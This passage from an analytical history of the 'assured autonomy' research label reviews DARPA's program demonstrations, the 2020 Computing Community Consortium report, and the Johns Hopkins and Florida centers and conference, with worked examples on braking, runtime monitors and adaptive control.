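Stopping after a camera fails does not make a vehicle safe if something nearby is moving. In *Eyes-Closed Safety Kernels*, Laine, Chiu and Tomlin (2020) worked out when a vehicle can still stay safe after losing sight of an obstacle. In their example, a car that is expected to keep a cat in view can plan to pass through a spot where the cat might have been, since it will see whether the cat is there. If the car may lose sight of the cat at any moment, it has to keep clear of everywhere the cat could have reached.

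Laine and colleagues treat this as a game against the worst possible obstacle. Let *d* be the vehicle's margin of safety, which is negative if the two collide. The value of a situation is

Each course of action open to the vehicle has a worst case, which is the smallest *d* that anything the obstacle can do would produce during a set period. *V* is the largest of these worst-case values.

The vehicle has to choose its whole course without seeing how the obstacle responds. The safety kernel is the set of situations in which *V* is zero or more. Computing it is slow, but engineers can do it in advance and store the result for the vehicle.

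A taxiing aircraft is a simple example, again with invented numbers. The aircraft moves at 10 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s², so it stops in 5 seconds after 25 meters. Its camera fails when a truck that can drive at up to 5 m/s is 60 meters ahead. In those 5 seconds the truck can come at most 25 meters closer, which leaves a gap of at least 10 meters, so the aircraft is inside the kernel for that period. If the truck had been 45 meters away, the aircraft would have had to slow to just under 9 m/s before the camera failed to stay in the kernel without steering away. The guarantee covers only those 5 seconds, and the truck could still hit the stopped aircraft afterward.

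This is a form of runtime assurance, like the Simplex architecture, for cases where the position of another object is unknown. It has the same weak point, because Laine and colleagues assume that someone else's detector has already detected the loss of sight. Their paper's example is a car and a moving obstacle, but DARPA tried the method on an aircraft.

### Three vehicles at the end of phase 1

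In January 2020, DARPA reported on the demonstrations that ended the first phase. After 18 months, the researchers were using a live aircraft and a real off-road vehicle. This was earlier than in Neema's 2017 example, which kept the work in simulation until the third phase.

Boeing provided a simulator and a small test aircraft. The task was to taxi along the centerline of an airfield and deal with obstacles. During the live exercise, the other teams' assurance tools detected an obstacle and the aircraft went around it. When the camera feed became noisy or obscured, the aircraft stopped until it could safely continue.

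These are the right behaviors, and unlike those in the braking and ReSonAte tests, they happened on a physical aircraft. But DARPA does not report the number of trials, false alarms or missed obstacles, the aircraft's speed, or how long it took to respond. DARPA also credits the eyes-closed kernel with both detecting the anomalous input and choosing the response, although Laine and colleagues explicitly left detection to others. The demonstration must have included a separate detector, and its error rate is perhaps the most important missing number.

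Collins Aerospace describes a related demonstration on Boeing's automated taxiing platform. Engineers simulated a defect in the learning component, and a monitoring system intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Cofer's *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* says that the design follows ASTM F3269, the 2017 standard for bounding the behavior of complex functions, and connects several different monitors to an assurance case. Choosing the defect in advance makes the demonstration clear, but it is an easier test than an unknown defect. Collins Aerospace provides videos of the results but no figures.

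**The Army's off-road vehicle.** HRL Laboratories tested its tools on a Polaris MRZR, a light vehicle with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points. To find obstacles, the vehicle's software has to separate the points on the ground from all the others. HRL used a machine-learning method for this and says it verified the method mathematically. An assurance monitor measured how far the vehicle's behavior departed from the mathematical model used in the proofs.

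The researchers used their tools to find situations in which the system might behave unsafely, then confirmed the unsafe behavior in simulation before testing the vehicle. The MRZR had to follow a planned path and steer around obstacles. According to DARPA, the lidar method identified the obstacles and performed significantly better than a baseline system.

DARPA does not specify how much better, what the baseline was, how many runs the vehicle completed or which properties HRL proved. A proof that small changes in the lidar points do not change the labels would be useful, but much weaker than a proof that the method never labels a rock as ground. HRL Laboratories' *The ExACT Tools for Safe Autonomy* describes an ambition to verify that any autonomous vehicle's guidance algorithms are correct and safe, but DARPA's account of one vehicle avoiding obstacles is not enough evidence for so broad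 a claim.

The rule that platform suppliers could not work on assurance methods also seems to have loosened. *Should You Rely on That AI?* (Rogers, Zacharias and colleagues, 2021), a set of panel slides, includes Neema's map of the program, which lists HRL both as one of the formal verification teams and, with the Army center, as a supplier of the ground platform. If the map is accurate, HRL helped supply the platform used to test its own tools.

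Northrop Grumman's undersea vehicle inspected infrastructure on the seafloor. It had to follow a set path without a prior map of the area. Its software came partly from ALC, Vanderbilt's toolchain, in which engineers can model a vehicle's architecture, collect data, train and verify its networks, and install the finished software. Karsai, Koutsoukos and colleagues describe the aim in *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* as turning the assurance argument into "a dynamic, operational concept". Hartsell and colleagues drew their bow-tie diagrams in ALC.

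DARPA reports that the vehicle navigated safely with only basic instructions, needed significantly less time and energy, and combined in one mission what would usually take several. These benefits come from making the vehicle more autonomous, and DARPA gives no figures for them. It also does not report how often the monitors raised an alarm, whether the alarms were correct, or how close the vehicle came to hitting anything, which one would want to know to judge assurance. Nor does it make clear whether the test took place in open water. Vanderbilt University's *Assurance-based Learning-Enabled CPS* describes the group's own underwater software, which runs a smaller vehicle, the BlueROV2, in simulation.

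Neema cautioned that all three needed important work before anyone could consider the technologies for real use. He said phase 2 would also address changing environments and better responses to contingencies.

### Later phases and the 2017 targets

Neema's original schedule put the phase 2 demonstration around January 2021 and a final "capstone" demonstration around April 2022. Public reports of either are hard to find, if any exist. Neema spoke on the panel with Rogers and colleagues on January 28, 2021, just as phase 2 was due to end. His slides show the program's architecture and list who was working on what, but include no results. In May 2022 a synopsis from the Pentagon's test office still described only the goals.

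There also seem to be no public scores for any of Neema's four targets, though DARPA may well have them in reports from its contractors. The table compares the targets with the closest results from individual teams' papers, which are not official scores.

| Measure | Phase 3 target | Closest published results |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of design-time proofs | 100 dimensions, 4–6 complex learned components | Proofs for systems with six state variables and one learned controller |
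| Monitoring overhead | 10% | For ReSonAte's car, about 6% more processor use, but 84% more graphics memory and nine times the execution time |
| Conditional evidence in the assurance case | 1,000 items | One hazard, with barriers that depend on nine conditions |
| Physical trials | A thousandth of the starting number | No count of trials |

The proofs for Penn's drone and Vanderbilt's cruise control each covered six variables, far short of 100 dimensions, though teams may have completed larger proofs. Nine conditions is close to the phase 1 target of ten items of evidence if each condition counts as one item, which is a generous reading.

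Whether the car met the overhead target depends on whether overhead means processor load or time per decision. Average processor load barely rose with the monitors, but the car made far fewer decisions in the same time. The driving network took 0.024 seconds per decision without monitors, 0.217 seconds with them, and 0.218 seconds with the risk calculation added. Nearly all of the extra time therefore came from the monitors, mainly the autoencoder. At 20 m/s, the car would travel half a meter between decisions without monitors and more than four meters with them.

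Cai and Koutsoukos's faster detector took 2.2 milliseconds. The network that estimated the distance took 3.9, so the detector added 56 percent to the running time, close to the phase 1 target of 50 percent. Their slower detector, an autoencoder, took 75 milliseconds when it used 20 versions of each image, although a new image arrived every 50 milliseconds. Cai and Koutsoukos nevertheless described the execution times as much smaller than the time between images.

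The most important omission is the number of physical trials, because the practical reason for the approach was to reduce them. Even with a count of taxi trials, someone would still have to show that the proofs and monitors justify as much confidence in the aircraft as thousands of ordinary trials would. No public result from the program seems to attempt this.

The program's software is easier to obtain than its scores. Hartsell and colleagues published the code for their car experiments, so another group can repeat their comparison of estimated and actual collisions. That comparison tests whether a dynamic assurance case gives the right level of confidence.

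## 2019–2020: the Computing Community Consortium workshops and report

In October 2019, as the first phase of DARPA's program was ending, a more varied group met in Arlington, Virginia, to discuss assured autonomy in general. Two more workshops followed, in Phoenix in February 2020 and online in July. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues published the results in October 2020 as *Assured Autonomy*, also the title of Neema's earlier briefing. Ufuk Topcu, of the University of Texas at Austin, chaired the seven organizers.

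### Who asked and who paid

Two groups of federal officials asked for the workshops, according to Topcu's slides on the report. Both belong to the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Program (NITRD), which Congress established in 1991 and which coordinates computing research across federal agencies. One group deals with robots and autonomous systems. According to NITRD, it dates from 2017, has 28 member agencies and grew out of the National Robotics Initiative, a federal funding program. The other group deals with "computing-enabled networked physical systems", roughly what DARPA calls cyber-physical systems. NITRD formed it in 2013 with 23 agencies.

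The Computing Community Consortium (CCC) sponsored the workshops. It is part of the Computing Research Association, which represents computing researchers in North America. The CCC says it helps researchers agree on ambitious ideas, then works with funding organizations to move those ideas "toward funding initiatives". A National Science Foundation (NSF) grant supported the report. The CCC offered to pay everyone's travel to the Phoenix meeting, according to the Computing Research Association's *Assured Autonomy Workshop #2*.

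A second sponsor was now paying for activities under the name "assured autonomy", though it funded meetings and a report rather than research. The CCC holds workshops partly to make a case for spending, which affects how to interpret the report's claims about existing programs.

### Who came

The report lists 75 participants. Of these, 39 worked at universities, 27 for the federal government (including 13 in defense), four for the Computing Research Association (CRA), three for companies, one for a trade association and one for a hospital. CRA's *Assured Autonomy Workshop Report Released* (2020) credits more than 100 people, and separate online panels may account for the difference.

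Nobody on the list gave DARPA as an affiliation. Three people came from organizations in DARPA's program: Darren Cofer of Rockwell Collins, John Launchbury of Galois and Rahul Mangharam of the University of Pennsylvania. Another three came from the Air Force Research Laboratory, which handled several of DARPA's contracts. Nobody came from Vanderbilt, HRL, Boeing or Northrop Grumman. Four people came from Johns Hopkins University, including two from its Institute for Assured Autonomy, which already used the term in its name. Others, such as an official of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and a researcher from OpenAI, had no obvious connection to the program.

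William Martin represented the National Security Agency at the first workshop. He joined DARPA in April 2021, according to ICAA's *Keynotes*, a page of speakers' biographies from a later conference. By May 2022 he was leading the Assured Autonomy program. The same biography lists him as co-chair of NITRD's group on networked physical systems, though he may not have held that post when the group asked for the workshops.

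Most of these participants had no visible stake in DARPA funding, which is weak evidence that the term was spreading independently of that funding. But accepting an invitation to a workshop doesn't mean adopting its title. Stronger evidence would be participants later using the term for their own work.

### Four definitions in two days

Participants at the first workshop did not agree on what assured autonomy was. Humphrey, Shrobe and colleagues (2020), in *Panel Summaries and Notes*, which Topcu compiled, record at least four accounts:

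- Howard Shrobe of MIT called it the expectation that a system making its own decisions will very probably do what people expect, and can explain its decisions.
- Meeko Oishi of the University of New Mexico wanted probabilistic assurances for systems in changing, uncertain environments.
- Cofer, speaking for aviation, said assurance means complying with air regulations by methods that the regulator accepts.
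- Ashley Llorens of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory began with the Oxford dictionary's "a positive declaration intended to give confidence". He added that people can trust an assured system to satisfy agreed guarantees.

Llorens's first definition is word for word the one Neema gave in 2017. The simpler explanation is that both took it from the dictionary, though Llorens could have taken it from Neema.

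The same machine could meet one of these definitions and fail another. A braking network that almost never misses an obstacle but cannot explain its decisions might meet Oishi's definition but would fail Shrobe's. Whether it met Cofer's would depend on the regulator. Missy Cummings, then at Duke University, thought the real problem was that assured autonomy is a process and not a thing. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas warned that the group risked taking on too broad a problem, and suggested using a single domain, anesthesia, as an example for all the others.

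The organizers defined assured autonomy more broadly than DARPA had. They wrote that it "is about understanding and mitigating risks of operating autonomous systems in our society". DARPA had used the term for evidence that a machine with learned components is safe and does its job. The newer definition does not require learning, a vehicle or evidence. The report's examples include robots that sort recycling and infrared cameras in buildings that could pick out people with fevers during the pandemic. Topcu and colleagues give safety and verification one of the report's nine chapters. The other eight cover security, certification, human trust, ethics, privacy, social effects, education and governance.

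### Why safety would not stay on its own

The discussions at the first workshop show that some of the eight extra chapters cover issues that arise directly from trying to make a machine safe.

The safety panel used code coverage as its example of why existing certification does not fit neural networks. Aviation engineers working to DO-178C, the industry's software standard, have to show that their tests run the whole program. An ordinary brake controller might run different code when the wheels slip, so if no test has made them slip, the coverage figure shows that some code was not run. A neural network's code mostly multiplies and adds in the same order for every image, so a single image can run all of it. The engineer then has full coverage and knows almost nothing about whether the network can detect a pedestrian. A researcher could solve the technical problem of testing networks and still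 have no accepted way to count that work toward certification.

Humphreys raised security and privacy in his account of self-driving cars. He said experts agree that the cars must be safer than human drivers but disagree about how much safer, with figures ranging from twice as safe (Elon Musk) to 1,000 times (Intel's Mobileye). His own guess was between 100 and 1,000 times. Under Kalra and Paddock's formula, the cars would have to drive about 27.5 billion miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that they are 100 times safer.

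Humphreys argued that a car on its own cannot be that safe at normal speeds, because it cannot see around things. He summed up the options as "cooperate, crawl, or crash". For example, a pedestrian could step out from behind a stopped bus 8 meters ahead of a passing car. With the 0.2-second delay and 5 m/s² braking of the earlier example, the car can stop in time only if it is going no faster than 8 m/s, or 18 miles per hour. It can receive a warning from another car across the street that somebody is about to cross, slow to 18 miles per hour at every bus, or keep its speed and risk hitting someone.

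When cars cooperate, the safety claim depends on data from strangers. An attacker could report that an occupied road is empty, or invent obstacles to make other cars move out of the way. Raw video is harder to fake than a message giving a pedestrian's position, but it also shows the pedestrian's face, and blurring the face makes the video harder to check. Humphreys guessed that safety would take priority over privacy. Heather Roff, of the Johns Hopkins laboratory, asked why anyone should assume that choosing one meant giving up the other.

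Launchbury and Miroslav Pajic of Duke offered partial technical answers. Pajic reported that authenticating 20 percent of the messages between vehicles was enough either to expose an attacker or to limit the harm. Launchbury suggested deleting shared data after the short time needed to make a decision.

The argument for including human trust drew on a hospital example from Julian Goldman of Massachusetts General Hospital. A patient presses a button for doses of a painkiller while a nurse watches the patient's blood oxygen from a desk down the hall. The alarm often goes off only because the patient has gripped the bed or a phone, so the nurse learns not to hurry. Then a relative presses the button while the patient is asleep. This time the alarm is real, but the nurse is used to false alarms and arrives after the patient has died of an overdose.

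Goldman's remedy was to monitor two signals and have the pump stop automatically and call the nurse when both show trouble. As a hypothetical example, if each signal independently gives a false alarm in 5 percent of hours, both will do so in only 0.25 percent of hours, or once in 400 hours instead of once in 20. The gain is smaller if the same movement disturbs both sensors, and requiring both signals means missing an emergency that affects only one. DARPA's teams faced the same trade-off with camera monitors.

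The remaining subjects are harder to connect. An engineer can put "the car deletes other people's video within ten seconds" into an assurance case and collect evidence for it, and the policy panel wanted privacy rules precise enough for a machine to check. It is much harder to find evidence for a claim about the social effects of driverless trucks. Topcu and colleagues say such trucks could make highways safer and shareholders richer while harming truck drivers and their families, without violating anyone's legal rights. These effects should be studied, but the people who study them share hardly any methods with the people who verify neural networks, and neither group can tell from the other's results whether assured autonomy has advanced.

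Topcu and colleagues more or less concede this. One of their thirteen findings is that the challenges are so broad that progress is hard to measure, and that researchers need new benchmarks and testbeds. The wider sense of the term therefore does worse than DARPA's on the first test for a field, which is having a shared problem with agreed measures. Even DARPA's own measures were incomplete.

### What carried over from DARPA's scheme

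In the chapter on safety and verification, the older technical package is still there in different words.

| Idea in DARPA's program | Counterpart in the report by Topcu and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Continual assurance | "design, provisionally verify, continually re-validate the assumptions, and continually iterate the design" |
| Conditional evidence | Say exactly what the assurance does and does not guarantee, and how sensitive it is to a change of context |
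| Dynamic assurance case | An assurance argument that keeps adapting as the context changes |
| Runtime assurance | Contain the influence of parts that are hard to verify, and check their outputs |

They also use DARPA's adjective "learning-enabled" to describe functions and elements. They expect engineers to be able to prove properties of a vehicle's controller but to rely on statistical evidence for its perception. Researchers at Vanderbilt, Penn and Berkeley were finding something similar.

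The resemblance does not prove that the ideas came from DARPA, because by 2019 several groups held much the same view, and the military laboratories had set out most of it in 2015. At the first workshop, Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon presented UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products that was then in preparation. The standard also relies on a structured safety argument, and Koopman explained that engineers would need to re-evaluate only the parts of the argument that an update affects. Craig Lennon of the Army Research Laboratory presented the Pentagon's goals for testing autonomy, which included "dynamic assurance for adaptive systems".

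In Neema's scheme, the assurance case changes but the design does not. Topcu and colleagues want engineers to keep revising the design as well. If a brake's monitor reports fog every morning, slowing down each time keeps the car safe, but engineers should eventually give the car a better sensor. Topcu and colleagues also want the changing assurance case to be transparent to everyone with a stake in it, including the public. They do not explain how to do either, and they describe no equivalent of the handoffs between Neema's four technical areas.

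### "No national research program"

The report's last finding is that the United States needs a national research strategy for assurance. Topcu and colleagues justify this by saying there was no coordinated approach, no organized community response and "no national research program searching for answers".

When Topcu and colleagues published their report, DARPA's program was in its second phase. NASA, which sent five people to the workshops, still had "assured autonomy" in the title of one of its research thrusts in 2019. Topcu and colleagues mention neither the program nor the thrust, and the word "DARPA" does not appear in their report.

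They must have known about the program. Cofer described it at the first workshop, and Laura Humphrey of the Air Force Research Laboratory included it in her summary of the safety panel. In one sentence, she listed two standards, UL 4600 and ASTM F3269, as new guidance and "DARPA Assured Autonomy" as an example of defense programs exploring new approaches. The final report mentions both standards but not the program. The omission may have been part of a general policy, since the report also leaves out other DARPA programs that speakers had discussed, on secure software and hardware.

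Perhaps the organizers thought DARPA's program too narrow to count, since it had one sponsor, concerned learned components in vehicles, and did not cover ethics, education or law. Some of the defense researchers at the workshop seem to have thought so too. The day after Cofer's talk, Signe Redfield of the Naval Research Laboratory said that her working group had no funding and that there had been no big funding program for the verification challenges it had collected. Lennon agreed that there was "not a giant pot of money" for assurance.

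The group had identified 26 challenges in 2014, and Redfield wrote in the slides for *Assuring Autonomy for Defense Systems* that researchers were adding new challenges faster than they solved old ones. Some match DARPA's program closely, such as how to verify a system that uses deep learning. Others fall outside it, such as how to make sure a model captures a task's implicit goals, or how to verify that a robot's body suits its job. The group was also still asking how much evidence is enough, a question it had raised five years earlier. Redfield added that universities had not traditionally researched how to verify autonomy, and that academics were willing to work on it but needed guidance about the problem.

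A less charitable explanation is that the organizers were arguing for new funding, which is easier to do if nobody is already funding the work. The CCC exists partly to make such arguments, and Topcu and colleagues say they want agencies to use the findings to build research programs. At the first workshop, Cummings said the country underfunds autonomy, Goldman said no funding agency was responsible for the medical side, and the space panel reported significant funding shortfalls at NASA.

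Both explanations may be true, but the sentence is wrong as written, because DARPA's program was a research program searching for answers, and a substantial one. The National Robotics Initiative, which many agencies supported, spent a little over $250 million in 12 years, or about $21 million a year. DARPA's program alone spent nearly $20 million a year, if Congress granted DARPA's 2020 request. Topcu and colleagues could have written that no program covered the whole problem, which would have been true and would still have supported their recommendation. But they would have had to mention DARPA's program and explain what it left out.

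Because of this omission, a student who learned the term from the report would not know that DARPA had a program called Assured Autonomy. The term had in one sense become independent of its sponsor, which funding labels seldom do, but it had also lost DARPA's definition. The student might therefore use it for almost anything that makes autonomous machines more acceptable. In early 2021, the CCC used "Assured Autonomy" as a tag on its blog for a two-part podcast about landing on Mars, and then for an online event about the future of AI.

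### The institutes and the robotics money

The workshops were supposed to end in a roadmap, and the Computing Research Association's *Assured Autonomy Workshop Series* says the third workshop created one, for use in "building and refining research and development programs". That workshop lasted about five hours, and the agenda in the association's *Assured Autonomy #3* gives participants half an hour in small groups to discuss the draft findings and another half hour for the recommendations. The published recommendations have no dates, costs or order of priority, and Topcu and colleagues call the report an invitation, not a final statement.

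Topcu and colleagues mainly recommend a "network of institutes on autonomy", coordinated by research sponsors. The institutes would bring together researchers from disciplines that seldom work together, connect universities with industry and government, and give the public and policymakers an objective source of information. They would presumably also train people. Topcu and colleagues cite a survey on education in aerospace autonomy, with 132 responses split about equally among universities, industry and government. Of the respondents from industry and government, 80 to 90 percent saw an urgent need for graduates with a background in autonomy, but only 30 percent were confident that new hires were ready. Academics ranked machine learning as the most important topic, while employers put safety, cybersecurity, system integration and certification first. The sample is small and covers one industry,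 but the results support the complaint that universities were not teaching assurance.

Such a network could have met the third test for a field by providing posts and training under the name on a national scale. Topcu and colleagues left its structure and working principles to a working group that NITRD and the Computing Research Association were to set up. The group would then campaign for the network. They did not say how many institutes there should be or what they would cost, so any interested agency would first have had to design the network. It is unclear whether a sponsor later took up the idea.

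Topcu raised a more modest idea in his slides: "Assured autonomy in NRI 4.0?" One of the two groups that requested the workshops had grown out of NRI, the National Robotics Initiative. A place in that program would have been much easier to get than a network of new institutes, because the program already had a budget, reviewers and annual deadlines.

In its 2021 call for proposals, *National Robotics Initiative 3.0*, NSF focused on integrating robotic technologies and promised a new round every February. By June 2022, however, NSF had ended the initiative with version 3.0. Its *NRI Sunset Announcement* directed researchers to Foundational Research in Robotics as the single program for such work (NSF, 2022). NSF closed the whole initiative rather than rejecting assured autonomy in particular, and people who worked on assurance could still apply to the robotics program. But they would be applying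 as roboticists, with no reason to put "assured autonomy" in their proposal titles.

NSF did take part in at least one later event with a similar name. CPS-VO's *Assured CPS Autonomy for 3D Urban Transportation Program Agenda* describes an online workshop on urban air transport, apparently held in June 2021. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems.) Topcu and colleagues' report had used urban air transport as an example. David Corman of NSF and Claire Tomlin of Berkeley opened the workshop. Companies that make or fly drones spoke next, followed by a policy panel that included Janet Napolitano, a former president of the University of California. Like the report, the program covered both engineering and policy, but for only one kind of machine. The event is only weak evidence that the name was spreading beyond people connected with DARPA's program, because Tomlin was also a co-author of the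 "eyes-closed" method that DARPA had tried on Boeing's aircraft.

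## University institutes and a conference under the name, from 2018 on

When Topcu and colleagues recommended a network of institutes in October 2020, two American research bodies already had "assured autonomy" in their names. Johns Hopkins University had founded an institute with its own money, and the Air Force was paying for a center led by the University of Florida. Neither appears to have relied on funding from DARPA's program, so both help show whether the name was useful without that funding.

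### Johns Hopkins pays for its own institute

The Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy belongs jointly to the university's Whiting School of Engineering, in Baltimore, and its Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), in Laurel, Maryland, which does much of its work for the military. According to LaPointe, Dahbura and colleagues (2021), in *The Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy*, the institute's budget came from a $30 million internal investment by the university president's office. The institute's first directors were Cara LaPointe of APL and Anton Dahbura of the engineering school.

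They use "assured" to mean "trustworthy", and apply it to machines that are always safe, secure, ethical and reliable, and that always do what they are supposed to do. This is a much stricter standard than DARPA's "measure of assurance", and nobody knows how to collect evidence that a machine is always ethical.

One of their imagined examples shows why they set it so high. In 2035, cameras find two gunmen in a Baltimore train station and an automatic system locks the doors around them. The same system could also lock travelers in with the gunmen. An engineer could write an assurance case with two claims, that the doors hold the gunmen and that nobody else is inside, but somebody still has to decide what the system should do when it cannot satisfy both. No proof or monitor can make that choice, so the institute works on policy as well as engineering. It has three "pillars":

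| Pillar | Aim | First projects |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Safe and reliable machines that withstand attack | Explaining deep networks; comparing software versions; verified learning for unmanned vehicles; recognizing objects that an attacker has altered or partly covered; learning that takes account of risk |
| Ecosystem | Machines that work predictably with people and older technology | A safety monitor for traffic control; traffic management for low-flying drones |
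| Policy and governance | Ethical machines that benefit everyone | Policy for self-driving cars; fairness and privacy in medical and automotive AI; robots that follow social norms indoors |

The institute chose these ten projects from proposals across the university, and work began in early 2020. The projects shared $6.5 million over two years, according to Johns Hopkins APL's *Johns Hopkins Researchers Advancing Safety of AI and Autonomous Machines in Society*. That averages $325,000 a year per project, enough for a few researchers.

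The traffic project, RADICS, applies runtime assurance to a simulated highway network, with a learning algorithm as the untrusted controller and conventional traffic control as the backup. Traffic control suits this design better than flying does because cities already have a backup in the methods they used for decades without machine learning.

The project on software versions examined how far old results still apply after an update, a question that road testing leaves open. For example, suppose the old version fails 20 of 1,000 simulated trips and the new version fails 30 of a different 1,000. If the versions were equally good, chance alone would make the new one look at least this much worse about 8 percent of the time. Suppose instead that both versions drive the same 1,000 trips, and the new one fails the same 20 and ten more. If neither version were better, each of those ten differences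 would be equally likely to go either way, so the chance of all ten going against the new version would be (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. The engineer also learns which ten trips to examine, and may find that they share a feature, such as a tunnel.

### Where the founders got the name

LaPointe and colleagues explain why the university needed the institute without mentioning DARPA's program. Johns Hopkins APL's *Johns Hopkins Institute Works to Assure the Nation's AI and Autonomous Systems* credits the idea to Dahbura and John Forte, a former APL executive. These accounts are weak evidence that Dahbura and Forte arrived at the name independently, because APL works closely with the Pentagon and by 2019 DARPA's program was in its second year. At the workshop that October, Llorens of APL gave the same dictionary definition of assurance that Neema had. LaPointe told Johns Hopkins APL in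 2022 that assured autonomy was "still a relatively new concept", although NASA had been using the phrase since 2013.

Johns Hopkins spent its own funds on assured autonomy, and no sponsor's call required it to use the phrase. This matters more than where the name came from, and it is what the fifth test for a field covers. A university may still hope to attract sponsors with a name they already like. In a job notice, *Executive Director, JHU Institute for Assured Autonomy Bloomberg Distinguished Professor*, the university asks for eminence in "the field of assured autonomy" and for programs that succeed partly by securing stable funding.

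James Bellingham has held that post since 2021. Johns Hopkins APL's *Marine Robotics Pioneer Bellingham to Lead Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy* reports that he spent more than 30 years developing autonomous underwater vehicles, most recently at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution. His distinguished professorship is in exploration robotics, not assured autonomy, according to Johns Hopkins APL's *IAA Executive Director Bellingham Joins Johns Hopkins as Bloomberg Distinguished Professor*.

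The institute was still active in 2025, when its posts advertised seminars, short talks by graduate students, and the work of its "challenge grant" teams, one of which studied how to make artificial agents act with helpful intentions (Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy, 2025). Five of the seminars dealt with robots in elder care, AI in hospitals, privacy law, benchmarks for responsible AI, and decisions under "distribution shifts", meaning conditions that differ from the training data. Only the last, by Anqi Liu of Johns Hopkins, has a title close to the problems in DARPA's program. Bellingham was still executive director in December 2025.

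### Teaching under the name

NSF funds a training project at Johns Hopkins called "From Cybersecurity to Assured Autonomy", according to HigherGov's grant record, *CyberCorps Scholarship for Service (Renewal)*. The project began in May 2022 and was still running in July 2026. The grant has grown from $1.5 million to $3.35 million and lasts until April 2028. Students take seminars and courses and do research projects in assured autonomy while they study for a master's degree in security informatics. In return for their scholarships, they must work in government cybersecurity for as long as they received support.

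The grant description defines assured autonomy as "a new field that merges cybersecurity and artificial intelligence". Protecting a spam filter from attack could count under that definition, but Neema's automatic brake might not if fog were its only problem. A graduate of this program and an engineer from one of DARPA's teams could both claim training in assured autonomy even though their training had little in common.

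NSF made the award through a general program for cybersecurity scholarships, so the applicants probably didn't need the phrase "assured autonomy" to qualify. They are therefore less likely than a DARPA contractor to have relabeled their work to please a sponsor. But the degree is in security informatics, and only part of the teaching uses the name.

### Florida's center for machines under attack

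The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) and the University of Florida launched the Center of Excellence in Assured Autonomy in Contested Environments in May 2019 with $6 million, according to AFRL's *University of Florida set to become home for Air Force research*. Its partners were Duke University, the University of Texas at Austin and the University of California, Santa Cruz.

"Contested" means an opponent may jam, falsify or listen in on a machine's signals. The Florida center therefore kept the "adversarial" goal of Neema's 2017 briefing, which DARPA later softened to "uncertain". The difference matters because an opponent can learn what a monitor looks for and avoid it.

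The center's publications include work on stealthy attacks, which are designed to avoid detection. Suppose a drone predicts its position each second from its speed and its last accepted satellite fix, and raises an alarm if the new fix is more than 2 meters from the prediction. A broken receiver would probably cause a jump large enough to set off the alarm. But an attacker who knows the rule can shift the signal by 1 meter each second, which stays within the limit and puts the drone 60 meters off course after a minute. A motion sensor that doesn't rely on satellites could reveal the drift, but its own errors also build up, so the drone has to choose which source to use.

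The University of Florida's *AFOSR Center of Excellence in Assured Autonomy in Contested Environments* lists six research topics, most of them about control theory, networks and security. One, on adaptation, is directly relevant to the adaptive controller in Neema's automatic brake, because a proof about that controller may no longer hold after it adapts. Control engineers can sometimes avoid this problem by proving a property of the learning rule instead of the controller at one moment.

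A textbook example with a single unknown number shows how. Let *x* be the machine's error, such as its distance from where it should be, and suppose that it changes according to

d*x*/d*t* = θ*x* + *u*,

where *u* is the command and θ is a constant that the engineer does not know. The controller keeps a running estimate *h* of θ. It commands *u* = −*kx* − *hx*, where *k* is positive, and changes its estimate at the rate d*h*/d*t* = γ*x*², where γ, also positive, sets how fast it learns. Now define

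*V* = *x*²/2 + (θ − *h*)²/(2γ),

which combines the machine's error with the error in what it has learned. Substituting the equations for *x* and *h* gives d*V*/d*t* = −*kx*². This is never positive, so *V* never grows, however much *h* changes. If *x* starts at 1 and *h* at 0, with θ = 2 and γ = 4, then *V* starts at 1. Since *x*²/2 can never exceed *V*, the error can never exceed √2, or about 1.41. The proof holds on Friday as well as on Monday.

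To calculate that bound in advance, the engineer needs a limit on how large θ could be. In a deep neural network, thousands of adjustable numbers replace *h*. Because the network only approximates the machine's behavior, the guarantee is usually that the error stays small, not that it disappears. The University of Florida lists several such controllers among its recent breakthroughs. They help control a vehicle, but they do not verify that its camera has detected a pedestrian.

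According to the university's 2025 overview, the center had a budget of more than $9 million over six years, half from the Air Force's office for basic research and half from the AFRL directorates for munitions, sensors and space vehicles. The center had helped support about 100 doctoral students and 15 postdoctoral researchers and had produced about 500 publications. That comes to about $90,000 per doctoral student, or $18,000 per publication if none of the money went to students, so other grants must have paid for much of the work. Many people passed through a center with this name, but they would not necessarily describe themselves as assured autonomy researchers.

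May 2025 marked six years since the center's launch. It is unclear whether the Air Force renewed the center, which matters for judging the name because the center's funding was its members' main tie to the name. One member, Matthew Hale, had already moved to Georgia Tech but stayed on the list.

The center counts as a separate funder from DARPA but not a very independent one, since both belong to the Defense Department and AFRL managed several of the contracts for DARPA's program. The center also shared people with the 2020 report. Its investigators included Pajic, who spoke at the first workshop, and Topcu, according to UCSC's *Center of Excellence*. So when Topcu and colleagues wrote that no national research program was looking for answers, their chair was working in an Air Force center for assured autonomy. The center was too small to be the national program they wanted, but readers would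 have benefited from knowing about it.

### A conference run by two universities

The International Conference on Assured Autonomy (ICAA) grew out of a 2019 event for Johns Hopkins staff. The institute and APL opened it to the public in March 2022 with IEEE, the engineering society. An early notice on EasyChair listed three organizers, all from Johns Hopkins. The plan in that notice was for people to attend online or in Fajardo, Puerto Rico, but the conference took place entirely online. APL hosted the second edition in June 2023, and Vanderbilt hosted the third in October 2024.

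The proceedings list each author's institution, so a count can show how far the conference reached beyond its hosts. The figures come from the contents pages of IEEE (2022), IEEE (2023) and IEEE's *2024 International Conference on Assured Autonomy* (2024).

| Edition | Papers | With a Vanderbilt author | With a Johns Hopkins author | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, online | 16 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
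| 2023, APL | 22 | 2 | 6 | 14 |
| 2024, Vanderbilt | 18 | 3 | 5 | 10 |

(Two of the 2022 papers had authors from both universities.)

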